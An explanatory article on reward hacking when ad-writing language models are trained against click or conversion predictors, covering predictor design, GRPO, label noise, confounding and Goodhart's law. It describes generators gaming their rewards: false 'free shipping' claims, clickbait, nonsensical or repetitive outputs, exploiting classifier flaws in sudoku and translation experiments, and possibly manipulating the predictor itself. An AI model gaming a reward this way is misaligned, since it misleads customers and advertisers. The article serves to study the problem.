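# Reward hacking when predicted clicks or conversions train a text generator

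## How a click or conversion predictor comes to train a text generator

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system scores well on its reward without achieving what the designers meant the reward to measure. It can happen in advertising when a company wants a language model, the generator, to write ads, emails or notifications that people act on. The company fits a second model, the predictor, to records of past texts and what people did on seeing them. It then trains the generator to write text that the predictor scores highly. Customers do not see the generator's drafts during this training, so where the predictor is wrong about customers, the generator learns the mistake.

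*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AdLlama, which rewords ads for Facebook's advertisers. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which writes search ads for the Chinese search company Baidu.

### From impression to purchase

An impression is one showing of an ad or message to one person. Some impressions lead to a click, and some clicks lead to a conversion, which is the action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Entire Space Multi-Task Model*, counted all three in the logs of the recommender system at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. They found 8.95 billion impressions, 324 million clicks and 1.774 million conversions. At those rates, 100,000 impressions of a single ad would bring about 3,620 clicks and 20 purchases,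 which gives three ratios:

- Click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, here 3.6%.
- Conversion rate (CVR) is conversions divided by clicks, here 0.55%.
- CTCVR is conversions divided by impressions, here 0.02%. It equals CTR times CVR.

(Usage varies. Jiang and colleagues write "conversion rate" for purchases per impression, which is CTCVR in these terms.)

The choice of ratio for the reward matters. Suppose a vaguer headline doubles the clicks to 7,240 while the same 20 people buy. CTR doubles, CVR halves and CTCVR stays the same. The headline therefore raises the reward for a generator trained on CTR but not for one trained on CTCVR.

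CTCVR is closer to what advertisers pay for, but it is much harder to measure. Jiang and colleagues call CTR a proxy for conversions and use it anyway, because conversions are so sparse that their rate is far noisier. At Taobao's rates, a new wording that raises both clicks and purchases by a tenth would take clicks from 3,620 to about 3,980 per 100,000 impressions, and purchases from 20 to 22. Chance alone moves the click count by about 60 and the purchase count by four or five. Telling the new wording from the old with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors) therefore takes roughly 23,000 impressions of each when measuring clicks, and about four million of each when measuring purchases.

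### Why not ask real customers

Scoring every text by running it as a live ad would take too many impressions and too much time. The Baidu system processes a batch of 1,440 at every training step, and its developers compare versions of it after 150 steps, by which point the predictor has scored at least 216,000 texts. Detecting differences of a tenth in CTR would take 23,000 live impressions for each text, or about five billion in total, which is more than half the number in the Taobao logs. The steps also have to run one after another, because each step changes the generator that writes the next batch. A live test takes days at best, and the one that compared AdLlama with its predecessor ran for ten weeks.

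A second objection to training on live traffic is that real users would see the many bad texts a generator produces before it learns to produce good ones, and might leave. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), who built an ad writer for Microsoft's search engine Bing, make this point in *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*. A predictor can score the same texts using only some computing time.

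### Two ways to fit the predictor

One approach estimates a click or conversion rate for each text. The Bing predictor, for example, takes the product's landing page (the page that a click leads to), the ad text and the ad's position on the results page, and estimates the probability of a click. Microsoft's researchers fitted it to about 207 million logged examples, each labelled 1 for a click or 0 for no click. When they later used it to score the generator's drafts, they set the position to the top slot for every draft, so that differences in position couldn't affect the scores.

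Such a model's scores don't have to be realistic rates if they are only used to rank texts. Clicks are rare, so the researchers discarded unclicked examples until there were two for every click. As a result, the predictor gives human-written ads an average click probability of 0.371, about ten times the CTR in the Taobao example. On held-out data, the Bing predictor ranked a clicked example above an unclicked one 83% of the time. But that test mixed ads for different products and queries, so some of this accuracy probably reflects what people were shopping for rather than how the ads were worded.

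The other approach is to learn from pairs of ads that differ only in wording, since wording is all the generator controls. Facebook advertisers had long been able to run several wordings of one ad with the same image, title and audience. From these sets, Jiang and colleagues kept wordings with at least 2,000 impressions and built about seven million pairs in which only the body text differed. They marked the wording with the higher CTR in each pair as the winner. They also tried a predictor that estimated the CTR of each text separately, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

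The standard model for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each text y, written for prompt x, a score r(x, y), and turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.8, the difference is 0.4 and A should win about 60% of the time. Fitting the model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded winners as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising the average of

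−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

This loss is 0.51 if A won and 0.91 if B won. If B won, fitting lowers A's score and raises B's, eventually moving B's above A's.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. A score is therefore not a click rate and does not convert into an expected number of clicks. The labels also omit the margin of each win, so a wording that won by 3.1% to 3.0% gets the same label as one that won by 3.1% to 1.0%.

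### One training step

With the predictor fixed, training the generator is a loop. At Baidu each pass starts from a prompt made up of a user's search query and information about the ad, such as its keywords and landing page. The generator writes five texts for that prompt, and the predictor estimates a CTCVR for each. (The real system adds rewards for quality and variety, left out here.) Say the estimates are 0.018%, 0.020%, 0.020%, 0.022% and 0.030%. The training program converts each one into an advantage:

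advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.022% and the standard deviation is about 0.0042%, so the advantages are −0.95, −0.48, −0.48, 0 and +1.91. The program then adjusts the generator's parameters to make the words of the fifth text more likely after that prompt and the words of the first three less likely. The fourth text has no effect because its advantage is 0. The program then repeats the process on new prompts with the slightly altered generator.

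If the five estimates had each been ten times closer to their mean, the advantages would have been identical. The formula doesn't distinguish a real difference between wordings from noise in the predictor.

This procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method behind AdLlama. Both make many small updates and clip them so that no single step can gain much by sharply changing a word's probability. PPO trains an additional model, the critic, to estimate the expected score, and rewards texts that beat the estimate. GRPO instead compares each text's score with the average for a group of texts written for the same prompt. This removes the need for a critic, which is typically as large as the generator, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). But it requires several texts per prompt, and *Reinforcement Learning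 from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO for this reason.

Under either method the generator does not chase the score alone. The usual objective is to maximise

expected score − β × KL(generator ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the generator as it was before this training. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the generator's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over texts the generator now writes, of the natural log of the ratio between each text's current probability and its probability under the reference model. If a slogan is now 20 times as probable as before, it contributes log 20, or about 3 nats. With β at 0.1, that adds a penalty of about 0.3, which the slogan's predicted score has to exceed the alternatives' by to offset. A smaller β lets the generator move further from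 the reference model to get higher predicted scores.

Best-of-n needs no training of the generator. The generator writes n texts and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) treats it as an optimisation method alongside PPO, since both push output towards texts the predictor scores highly. The KL divergence from the reference model grows slowly with n. It equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 6.6 for n = 2,048. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper on training with human judgements, tested n up to 2,048 and compared the results with PPO. At the same average score, human judges rated the two methods' texts about equally good, but PPO had a larger KL divergence from its starting point, so KL divergences are not directly comparable between the two methods.

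### The first systems

Early ad-writing software filled slots in templates ("Purchase Your Dream ___"). In their survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023) name Hughes and colleagues (2019) as pioneers of the reinforcement-learning approach. Hughes and colleagues treated a search ad as a summary of the landing page and used predicted click-through rate (CTR) as the reward. Their method, self-critical training, compares a text sampled at random from the generator's distribution with one built by always taking the most probable next word. If the sampled text has the higher predicted CTR, training makes its words more likely.

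The Bing researchers noted two years later that more than 15% of the generated ads were nonsense, broken or otherwise bad. There was no live test, so it was unclear whether the ads attracted anyone.

Wang and colleagues at Microsoft started from a stronger pretrained language model and added two terms to the predicted click probability. The first rewarded each word that matched the advertiser's own ad, because the predictor had learned only from human-written ads and its scores were most reliable on similar texts. The second penalized phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site" when they appeared neither on the landing page nor in the advertiser's ad. To compile the list of phrases, the researchers identified the common words and word pairs that raised the predicted click probability most, then reviewed them by hand.

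Before any reinforcement learning, the generator's ads had a mean predicted click rate of 0.290, and 7.4% of them broke a phrase rule. Training on the full reward, including the phrase penalty, raised the mean predicted click rate to 0.312 and reduced violations to 0.5%. Training without the penalty raised the predicted rate to 0.357, but 84% of the ads broke a rule, and almost all of those contained words like "official" or "free".

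Human judges rated 92.9% of the full system's ads as good overall, compared with 90.9% for the same language model without reinforcement learning and 69.2% for the self-critical method. In a live test on Bing, the full system got 1.3% more clicks per results page than the better of two baselines.

### Two gaps

The Bing paper describes two different ways this kind of training can go wrong. The generator may produce strange texts, such as strings of attractive fragments, that have a very high predicted click rate but that hardly anyone would click. Or it may write an otherwise normal ad that promises free shipping the seller does not offer, and people may click it.

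The strings of fragments exploit the gap between the clicks or conversions predicted for a text and those it would get if it ran. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the goal of ad writing as the CTR of the generated ad minus the CTR of the human-written one, both measured on live traffic. A newly generated text has no live data yet, so the training loop uses the predictor's estimate instead. If the predictor estimates 30 purchases per 100,000 impressions and the ad gets 18, the estimate was 12 too high. A large enough live test will reveal this error, and a better predictor will reduce it.

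Neither remedy fixes the false promise of free shipping, where the gap is between true outcomes and what buyers and advertisers want. All 30 predicted purchases may occur, with ten made by people who would not have bought if they had known about the delivery charge. A live test would count this as a success. A more accurate predictor would, if anything, make the problem worse, because it learns more precisely how well the false promise sells. Rewarding clicks also widens the gap for advertisers, since a real click from someone who then leaves is of no use to them.

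The text alone does not always show which gap caused the problem. The live test on Bing used the version with the phrase penalty, so nobody knows whether the many ads containing "official" and "free" would have drawn the extra clicks predicted for them.

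## Where conversion predictors are wrong

Advertising records have several flaws, and each one leads a predictor trained on them to overrate a particular kind of text.

### Noise

Take two ads with true CTRs of 3.1% and 3.3%, roughly the rates that advertisers got without and with AdLlama in its live test. Give each ad 2,000 impressions, the minimum that Jiang and colleagues set for their training pairs. The ads will average 62 and 66 clicks, but chance moves both counts. The variance of a click count is impressions × CTR × (1 − CTR), so the arithmetic runs:

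- 2,000 × 0.031 × 0.969 = 60.1 for the weaker ad
- 2,000 × 0.033 × 0.967 = 63.8 for the stronger ad
- √(60.1 + 63.8) = 11.1 clicks for the standard deviation of the difference

The stronger ad's expected lead of 4 clicks is only 0.36 standard deviations, so it gets more clicks in about 64% of such pairs (counting a tie as half). In the other 36%, the label favors the weaker ad.

Ranking the same ads by conversions is only slightly better than chance. If 5% of clicks convert, the expected counts are 3.1 and 3.3. The difference is 0.2 conversions, with a standard deviation of √(3.1 + 3.3), or about 2.5. The stronger ad gets more conversions 45% of the time, the weaker one gets more 39% of the time, and they tie 16% of the time. If ties are split evenly, the ranking is correct 53% of the time.

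Noisy labels also limit how accurate a predictor can appear. A predictor that knew both true CTRs would still agree with the recorded winner in only 64% of such pairs, so the 57% that AdLlama's predictor scored on held-out pairs is better than it looks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) reports 86.5% for a language model fitted to the results of headline tests at the news site Upworthy. But that score covers only the most clearly separated pair from each test, and only where the difference was statistically significant. A third of the tests had no such pair. Given each full set of headlines (about four on average), the same model picked the most-clicked one 46% of the time.

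Random errors tend to cancel out over many ads, so with seven million pairs, noise alone should not badly distort the score of a common phrase like "free shipping". Rare phrases are more of a problem. Suppose 10,000 phrases have no effect on clicks and each appears in five pairs. About 310 of them will be in the winning ad all five times by luck. The predictor will tend to overrate these phrases, and a generator can then put them in every ad.

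Machine-written ads are cheap to produce, so there are more of them and less data on each. According to *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026), a single ad shown to a single audience segment now gathers only a handful of impressions. The paper also notes that typical click predictors output a single number with no calibrated uncertainty. A phrase that got a few clicks by chance can therefore get the same score as one that has done well over many impressions.

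Errors that follow a pattern do not cancel out. If longer texts pushed the button to where people's thumbs rest, for instance, accidental taps would make long texts look attractive. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed how few patterned errors can cause reward gaming in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They turned sudoku into a writing task in which the generator sees the first 36 to 80 cells of a solved grid and fills in the rest. The reward came from a classifier trained on a million grids labelled valid or invalid. Five hundred of the grids labelled valid were invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7.

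The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids, but in a separate check it classified all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 as valid. After the generator was trained against it, about 85% of the generated grids ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A generator trained to imitate the grids labelled valid, including 500 invalid grids that had been mislabelled, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

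### Images, audiences and neighbouring words

Confounding occurs when something other than the wording affects clicks and is also correlated with certain wordings. Say a fashion brand with striking photographs and loyal followers often writes "just landed". A predictor that compares CTRs across all advertisers will overestimate how much the phrase raises clicks, because the photographs and followers raise them too. The generator may then use "just landed" in an ad for a plumber's boiler service, where it doesn't fit.

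Comparing texts within a single ad or test removes much of this error. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta whose predictor learns only from how texts ranked within the same randomised experiment. The system does not compare engagement rates between experiments, because audience, season, placement and campaign goal all shift the baseline.

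Jung and An make the same correction inside a formula for the click rate:

predicted CTR of headline j in test i = σ(αᵢ + score of headline j)

All headlines in a test share the same article, image and lead paragraph, and a single number, αᵢ, represents the appeal of that shared material. If every headline on a celebrity story has a click rate of about 3% and every headline on a tax story about 0.5%, the α values account for the gap, so the scores only need to reflect differences between headlines on the same story. This version reached 87.4% on the Upworthy pairs, within a percentage point of the version that compares the headlines in a test directly.

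A company without experiments of its own might ask a language model which text people will click. On the same pairs, the model that reached 86.5% after fitting was right only 53.7% of the time when Jung and An asked it directly, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time. The smaller model favored headlines phrased as questions, even though questions lowered clicks at Upworthy, so its answers would be a poor reward that taught a generator to write more of these headlines.

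Even different wordings of the same ad may reach different people. Meta chooses which ad to show someone through an auction that takes into account both the advertiser's bid and the predicted chance that this person will respond. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) compared the audiences of competing versions in 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms, using age, sex, past activity and dozens of other measures. In 22% of these comparisons, the averages differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In tests that compared people eligible to see an ad with a randomly chosen control group, the averages differed that much in only 0.16% of comparisons.

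Suppose people over 60 click on 4% of ads and people under 30 click on 2%, whatever the wording. If the platform shows wording A mostly to the older group (70% to 30%) and wording B mostly to the younger, A gets a CTR of 3.4% and B gets 2.6%. A predictor trained on these clicks then rewards A's style. On Facebook the advertiser might really get the extra clicks, because the auction would keep showing A mostly to older people. Burtch and colleagues stress that most advertisers want to know this combined effect of wording and audience. But A's advantage would disappear in an email to a fixed list.

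AdLlama's training pairs may have this problem. The ads in each pair differed only in body text, but Jiang and colleagues took them from a Facebook tool that automatically optimises which wording to show. Burtch and colleagues did not study that tool, so the size of any bias is unknown. In ordinary A/B tests, they found no measurable imbalance when the competing versions had identical goals, targeting, budgets, bids and placements. Only three tests in their main sample met that standard, though they found 17 more over a two-year period.

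Matching the image and audience also doesn't separate a word's effect from that of the words around it. If skilled copywriters favour a certain emoji, a predictor may reward the emoji instead of the skill. Pang and colleagues found a close parallel in machine translation. Their reward model had learned from Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked errors, and the experts had found nothing wrong with 98.3% of the ellipses. As a translator trained on this reward, the share of its translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a translator trained by imitation alone. In another run, the translator overused "conduct", writing that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence".

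They reproduced the effect in sudoku with correct labels. This time 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number in the last nine cells, so a classifier could do very well by checking for repeats there. The classifier scored 99.9% on held-out grids. Early in training, the generator produced about 133,000 grids without such a repeat. Their average reward was 0.98 or higher, but 92.8% of them were invalid.

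### People who did not click

A conventional CVR predictor learns only from impressions that led to a click, because only those show whether a click turned into a purchase. It then has to score all impressions, clicked or not. Ma and colleagues call this sample selection bias. People choose what to click, so those who clicked on past ads may be quite different from those a new text would attract.

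Clickbait benefits from this. The vaguer headline in the earlier example doubled clicks without adding to the 20 purchases. A predictor trained mostly on clicks on plain headlines may keep its CVR estimate at the original 0.55%, multiply it by the doubled CTR and forecast 40 purchases. According to *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effect on CVR with Targeted Regularization* (2026), generous coupons with strict terms can also greatly raise the chance of a click while lowering the chance that the click leads to a purchase.

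Ma and colleagues' remedy is the entire-space multi-task model, a design that the Baidu predictor follows. It applies the identity CTCVR = CTR × CVR to each impression, with x standing for everything known about that impression:

P(click and conversion | x) = P(click | x) × P(conversion | click, x)

One network estimates the CTR and another the CVR. Fitting them means minimising, over all impressions, the sum of

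loss(click, predicted CTR) + loss(click and conversion, predicted CTR × predicted CVR)

where the loss penalises probabilities that were far from what happened. There is no separate term for CVR. The model adjusts its CVR estimates only so that their product with CTR matches the purchases per impression. An unclicked impression therefore still contributes, as one that brought no purchase. At Taobao this makes the training data about 28 times as large. The two networks also share the layer that converts users and items into vectors, so the CVR network benefits from the far more plentiful click data.

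Dividing a separate estimate of CTCVR by one of CTR would also cover every impression. But CTR is small, so a slight error in it can change the ratio a lot, and the resulting CVR can exceed 1. Multiplying CTR by CVR to get CTCVR avoids both problems.

On the public sample of the Taobao logs, this model ranked an impression that led to a purchase above one that did not 65.3% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the conventional model. When it is used to train a text generator, clickbait in the logs lowers its predictions for similar text, because the second loss term accounts for clicks that did not lead to purchases. Its prediction for a new headline is still a guess if the logs contain no similar headlines.

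The model also doesn't observe whether someone who scrolled past would have bought after clicking. *Large-scale Causal Approaches to Debiasing Post-click Conversion Rate Estimation with Multi-task Learning* (2019) gives more weight to clicks that were unlikely to happen, so that they stand in for similar people who did not click. *On Predicting Post-Click Conversion Rate via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) is a more recent attempt at the same problem. Ma and colleagues also assume that a click precedes every conversion. If someone remembers a shop's name from an ad and types in the address later, the log records no conversion for that ad, which puts texts that make the name memorable at a disadvantage.

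### Late purchases and late refunds

Some people buy days or weeks after clicking. If the company fits its predictor before they buy, the log lists their clicks as failures. The ranking would not change if every text lost the same share of its purchases, but some wordings probably lose more than others. Suppose a mattress ad that says "Sale ends tonight" brings 8 purchases on the first day and 2 later, while one that says "Try it for 100 nights" brings 5 on the first day and 10 later. The first ad leads 8 to 5 after one day, so a predictor fitted to one-day labels would reward urgent wording, even though the second ad eventually sells more, 15 to 10.

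*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) measured how much early labels miss in a public log of about 16 million clicks from the advertising company Criteo, with delays of up to 30 days. After 12 hours, the labels held 0.24 of a possible 0.53 nats of information about the final outcomes, and after 30 days they held 0.52. Still, at short waiting times, a predictor fitted to the early labels was only about 2 points worse at ranking clicks than one that had the final labels. That gap is an average over all kinds of clicks, so the error could be larger when the predictor compares an urgent and a patient wording of the same ad.

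Waiting a month fixes most of the labels but leaves the predictor a month out of date. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, avoid having to choose by dividing the waiting period into windows. Each window has its own output, which estimates the chance of a purchase in that window given none before it. A click from yesterday can already train the first-day output, while the later outputs wait for older clicks. The estimates h₁, h₂ and so on then combine into a single probability:

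P(conversion) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

If the chances of a purchase are 0.3% for the first day, 0.2% for the rest of the week and 0.1% for the rest of the month, the total is just under 0.6%. A slow-selling text gets credit for purchases that have not happened yet, as long as similar older texts also sold slowly.

Refunds cause the opposite error, since the log counts a purchase as a success until the buyer returns the item. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Xiamen University and Alibaba used Taobao data to predict purchases that buyers would keep. One model estimated kept purchases directly and predicted 24% too many. Another estimated purchases and refunds separately, then combined them, and its prediction was 4% too high. A generator rewarded for purchases before refunds are counted could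 get a higher reward by exaggerating a product's merits.

### Machine-written text

Predictors may also have to score texts unlike any in their training data. AdLlama's predictor was trained only on human-written English ads of 100 to 1,000 characters, but during the generator's training it had to score whatever the generator wrote.

In a third sudoku experiment by Pang and colleagues, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier was 96.5% accurate on held-out grids and accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but it accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. The generator reached an average reward above 0.8, although fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

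The same thing happened with real text. One reward model judged whether a summary was faithful to a set of articles. The shortest summary in its training data was seven tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but the generator learned to write summaries of one or two tokens more than 90% of the time. Another experiment used BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, as the reward. Only 0.02% of BLEURT's training examples were heavily repetitive, meaning that over 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats. On long inputs, BLEURT gave heavily repetitive translations an average score of 42.7 and normal ones 42.3. The generator's long translations became more repetitive as its BLEURT score rose.

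Those outputs were obviously bad. Fluent machine-written ads are a harder test, and it is unclear whether learned rankers generally favour them. Most of the evidence comes from search models, which rank passages by relevance to a query. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that such models inherently overrate text with low perplexity, whose words a language model can easily predict. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity.

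Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, suggest that search models' preference for machine-written text comes from their training data. They tested models on a collection containing a human-written and a machine-written version of each passage. Before fine-tuning on labelled searches, the Contriever model ranked the human-written version of the right passage first for 27.7% of scientific queries and the machine-written version first for 22.7%. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search data, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Fine-tuning on machine-written passages also produced a strong preference for them. Perplexity, measured with the search models themselves, predicted relevance hardly better than chance.

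Xion and Nejdl's explanation seems more convincing, because the same model's preference changed when its training data changed. It also fits *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which found no general preference for machine-rewritten text in a language model that judged relevance. A click predictor could therefore favor or disfavor machine-rewritten text, and its owner would have to test it to find out.

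There is less evidence from advertising. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) had an AI model rate ads made by pairs of people and by people working with an AI. The model rated the ads made with an AI higher for text and expected clicks. In a field test on the social network X, the two groups of ads did not differ in how long people spent viewing the material. This only hints that the model's ratings were too generous, because the test measured viewing time rather than clicks.

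Lee and colleagues used a predictor fitted to real experiments to help a language model refine human-written texts, then tested 40 of the results against 10 human-written texts. The text the predictor ranked first finished 43rd out of 50. Six refined texts beat the best human one, and five of those were in the predictor's top 30. This is weak evidence that the predictor works, since a random choice of 30 would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time. However, the predictor had already helped select the refined texts, so any weak ones it could easily identify were probably gone.

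### Why held-out logs miss these errors

Predictors are usually tested on a part of the log held out from fitting, but that part has the same flaws as the rest. If accidental taps made long texts look good in the training data, they do so in the test data too, and a predictor that favours long texts scores higher for it. The same is true of a phrase that benefits from a brand's photographs. A test set of only clicked impressions cannot show how a CVR predictor handles people who didn't click. If the log closes after a day, purchases made the following week count as failures in both the training and test data.

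Testing on later dates is stricter than testing on a random sample, and *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) recommends it for checking calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. It can show that a predictor is out of date, but it does not correct mislabelled outcomes or add texts that nobody has run. Calibration also matters less here than in bidding for ad space, because an error that inflates every estimate by the same percentage does not change GRPO's advantages, and the harmful errors are those that differ between texts written for the same prompt.

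A predictor's accuracy is also an average over the texts in the log, and the generator writes a different mix. In the first sudoku experiment, the mislabelled grids made up 0.05% of the data, so mistakes on such grids could hardly affect the predictor's test score. Once 85% of the generator's output ended in 7, those mistakes almost entirely determined the predictor's accuracy on that output.

Pang and colleagues could expose the flaw because anyone can check whether a sudoku grid is valid. An advertiser cannot check a new text this way, because its true CTCVR is unknown until people have seen it.

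## Why optimisation finds the predictor's errors

Suppose a system writes 30 versions of an ad and keeps the one the predictor scores highest. A text can score high because it is good or because the predictor overestimates it, and for the winner both are usually true. The more versions the system compares, the larger the overestimate of the winner tends to be. This happens even with a well-built predictor. Training a generator on the predictor's scores with PPO or GRPO has a similar effect.

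### Selection on noise

The simplest model treats each score as a sum:

score = true value + noise

If the two parts are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

expected true gain = predicted gain × Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(noise)]

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and both gains are measured relative to the average text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to explain part of what happens when a language model is trained against a learned model of human preferences.

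The fraction is the slope of a line on a plot of every possible text, with score on the horizontal axis and true value on the vertical. When the true value and the noise are both normally distributed, the average true value at each score lies on this straight line. Its slope is the covariance of score and true value divided by the variance of the score. Independent noise adds nothing to the covariance, so the numerator is the variance of the true value. Noise does add to the variance of the score, so the denominator is the sum of both variances.

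Suppose the true click-through rates (CTRs) of an ad's possible wordings have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and the predictor's errors are independent of them, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The variances are 0.01 and 0.04, so true differences account for 0.01/0.05, or 20%, of the variance in predicted CTR. If the predictor puts a wording 0.5 points above average, its true CTR will be about 0.1 points above average.

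These variances are hard to measure, but pairwise accuracy can stand in for them. Under the same normal model, a predictor that picks the better of two texts with probability p has a correlation with the truth of

sin(π(p − ½))

which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect predictor. The 57% accuracy of AdLlama's predictor gives about 0.22. The best of 30 texts scores 2.04 standard deviations above average, on average. Its expected true gain is the correlation times that, or about 0.45 standard deviations. A perfect predictor would have found a text 2.04 standard deviations better than average.

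The figure of 0.22 underestimates AdLlama's correlation with true CTR, because the recorded winners are noisy. If a perfect predictor would match them only 64% of the time, as in the earlier example, its correlation with the recorded results would be 0.43. AdLlama's correlation with true CTR would then be 0.22 / 0.43, or about 0.51, and the best of 30 would gain about one standard deviation.

A predictor's accuracy is only a rough guide to the quality of text optimised against it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models (predictors of human preference) on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each as the truth for judging the others. Optimising against more accurate models tended to produce better text, with rank correlations of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but models of similar accuracy could give quite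 different results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead when the test texts differ substantially from the generator's own. This mismatch may not be the whole explanation, since Wen and colleagues found that testing on texts from the model they were about to optimise did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor of the results.

### Disappointment without decline

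In this model, selecting from more texts always helps, but with diminishing returns. With a correlation of 0.22, the highest-scoring of 1,000 texts gains about 0.71 standard deviations, and the highest-scoring of a million gains about 1.06. The advertiser gets less than predicted but, on average, never less than from a random text.

The disappointment is also easy to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest problem of its kind to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". Here, that means multiplying every predicted gain by the fraction above, which removes the bias from the forecast but doesn't change the ranking of the texts.

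In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the true reward rose and then fell as training went on. They concluded that either the noise did not meet the model's assumptions or the pattern had another cause.

Correlation between the predictor's error and the true value is not enough to explain why true value falls under optimisation. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow this correlation but keep the two jointly normal. Among the very top scorers, the score is then almost useless for telling better from worse, yet their average true value keeps rising as selection gets stricter. The proof covers errors that vary less than the true value, which excludes weak predictors. Even for weak predictors, though, joint normality makes average true value a linear function of the score. It can decrease with the score only if the predictor was worse than chance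 from the start, so a rise followed by a fall requires a nonlinear relationship.

### Why the true outcome can fall

The general name for these problems is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms: regressional (selection on noise), extremal, causal and adversarial.

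**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Often the predictor has learned a simple rule that is roughly right for the texts in the log and wrong beyond them. As an illustration, suppose logged ads contain at most two urgent phrases ("Hurry", "Last chance"), and the predictor fits a straight line to their CTRs:

| Urgent phrases | Predicted CTR | True CTR |
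| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.01% | 3.00% |
| 1 | 3.13% | 3.16% |
| 2 | 3.25% | 3.24% |
| 4 | 3.49% | 3.16% |
| 6 | 3.73% | 2.76% |

The line is never off by more than 0.03 points within the logged data, but a generator that follows it to six urgency phrases produces a worse ad than an ad with none. In other cases the predicted relationship holds up to a threshold, beyond which the real one changes abruptly, as when one more exclamation mark sends an email to the spam folder.

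Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the decline they measured. Their example is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The sudoku classifier trained only on grids ending in 1 failed in the same way.

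**Causal Goodhart** results from confounding, where a feature correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, choosing existing ads that contain the fashion brand's "just landed" would work, because the phrase picks out the brand's ads, which get more clicks. Best-of-n chooses among texts in which a language model put the phrase, whoever the advertiser is, so the phrase no longer identifies the brand's ads.

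Gao and colleagues expect causal errors to behave much like noise, which wastes effort without doing harm. In a short ad, causal errors can also do harm, because a useless phrase may replace the price.

**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with different aims. For example, a website that earns money per click might run bots that click any ad containing "free", and the predictor would then learn to expect more clicks on ads with that word. A capable enough generator could in principle manipulate the predictor itself. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to do this, but those models date from the GPT-3 era.

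### Heavy-tailed errors

The true outcome can also stop improving because a few errors are enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. That is, for every positive t, e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit as x increases. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses generators trained with a KL penalty. It proves that if the scores of the reference model's texts are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any average score, however high, and any KL divergence from the reference model, however small, some generator achieves that score within that divergence. If the texts' true value is light-tailed, such a generator can achieve that score while being no better than the reference model at the actual task.

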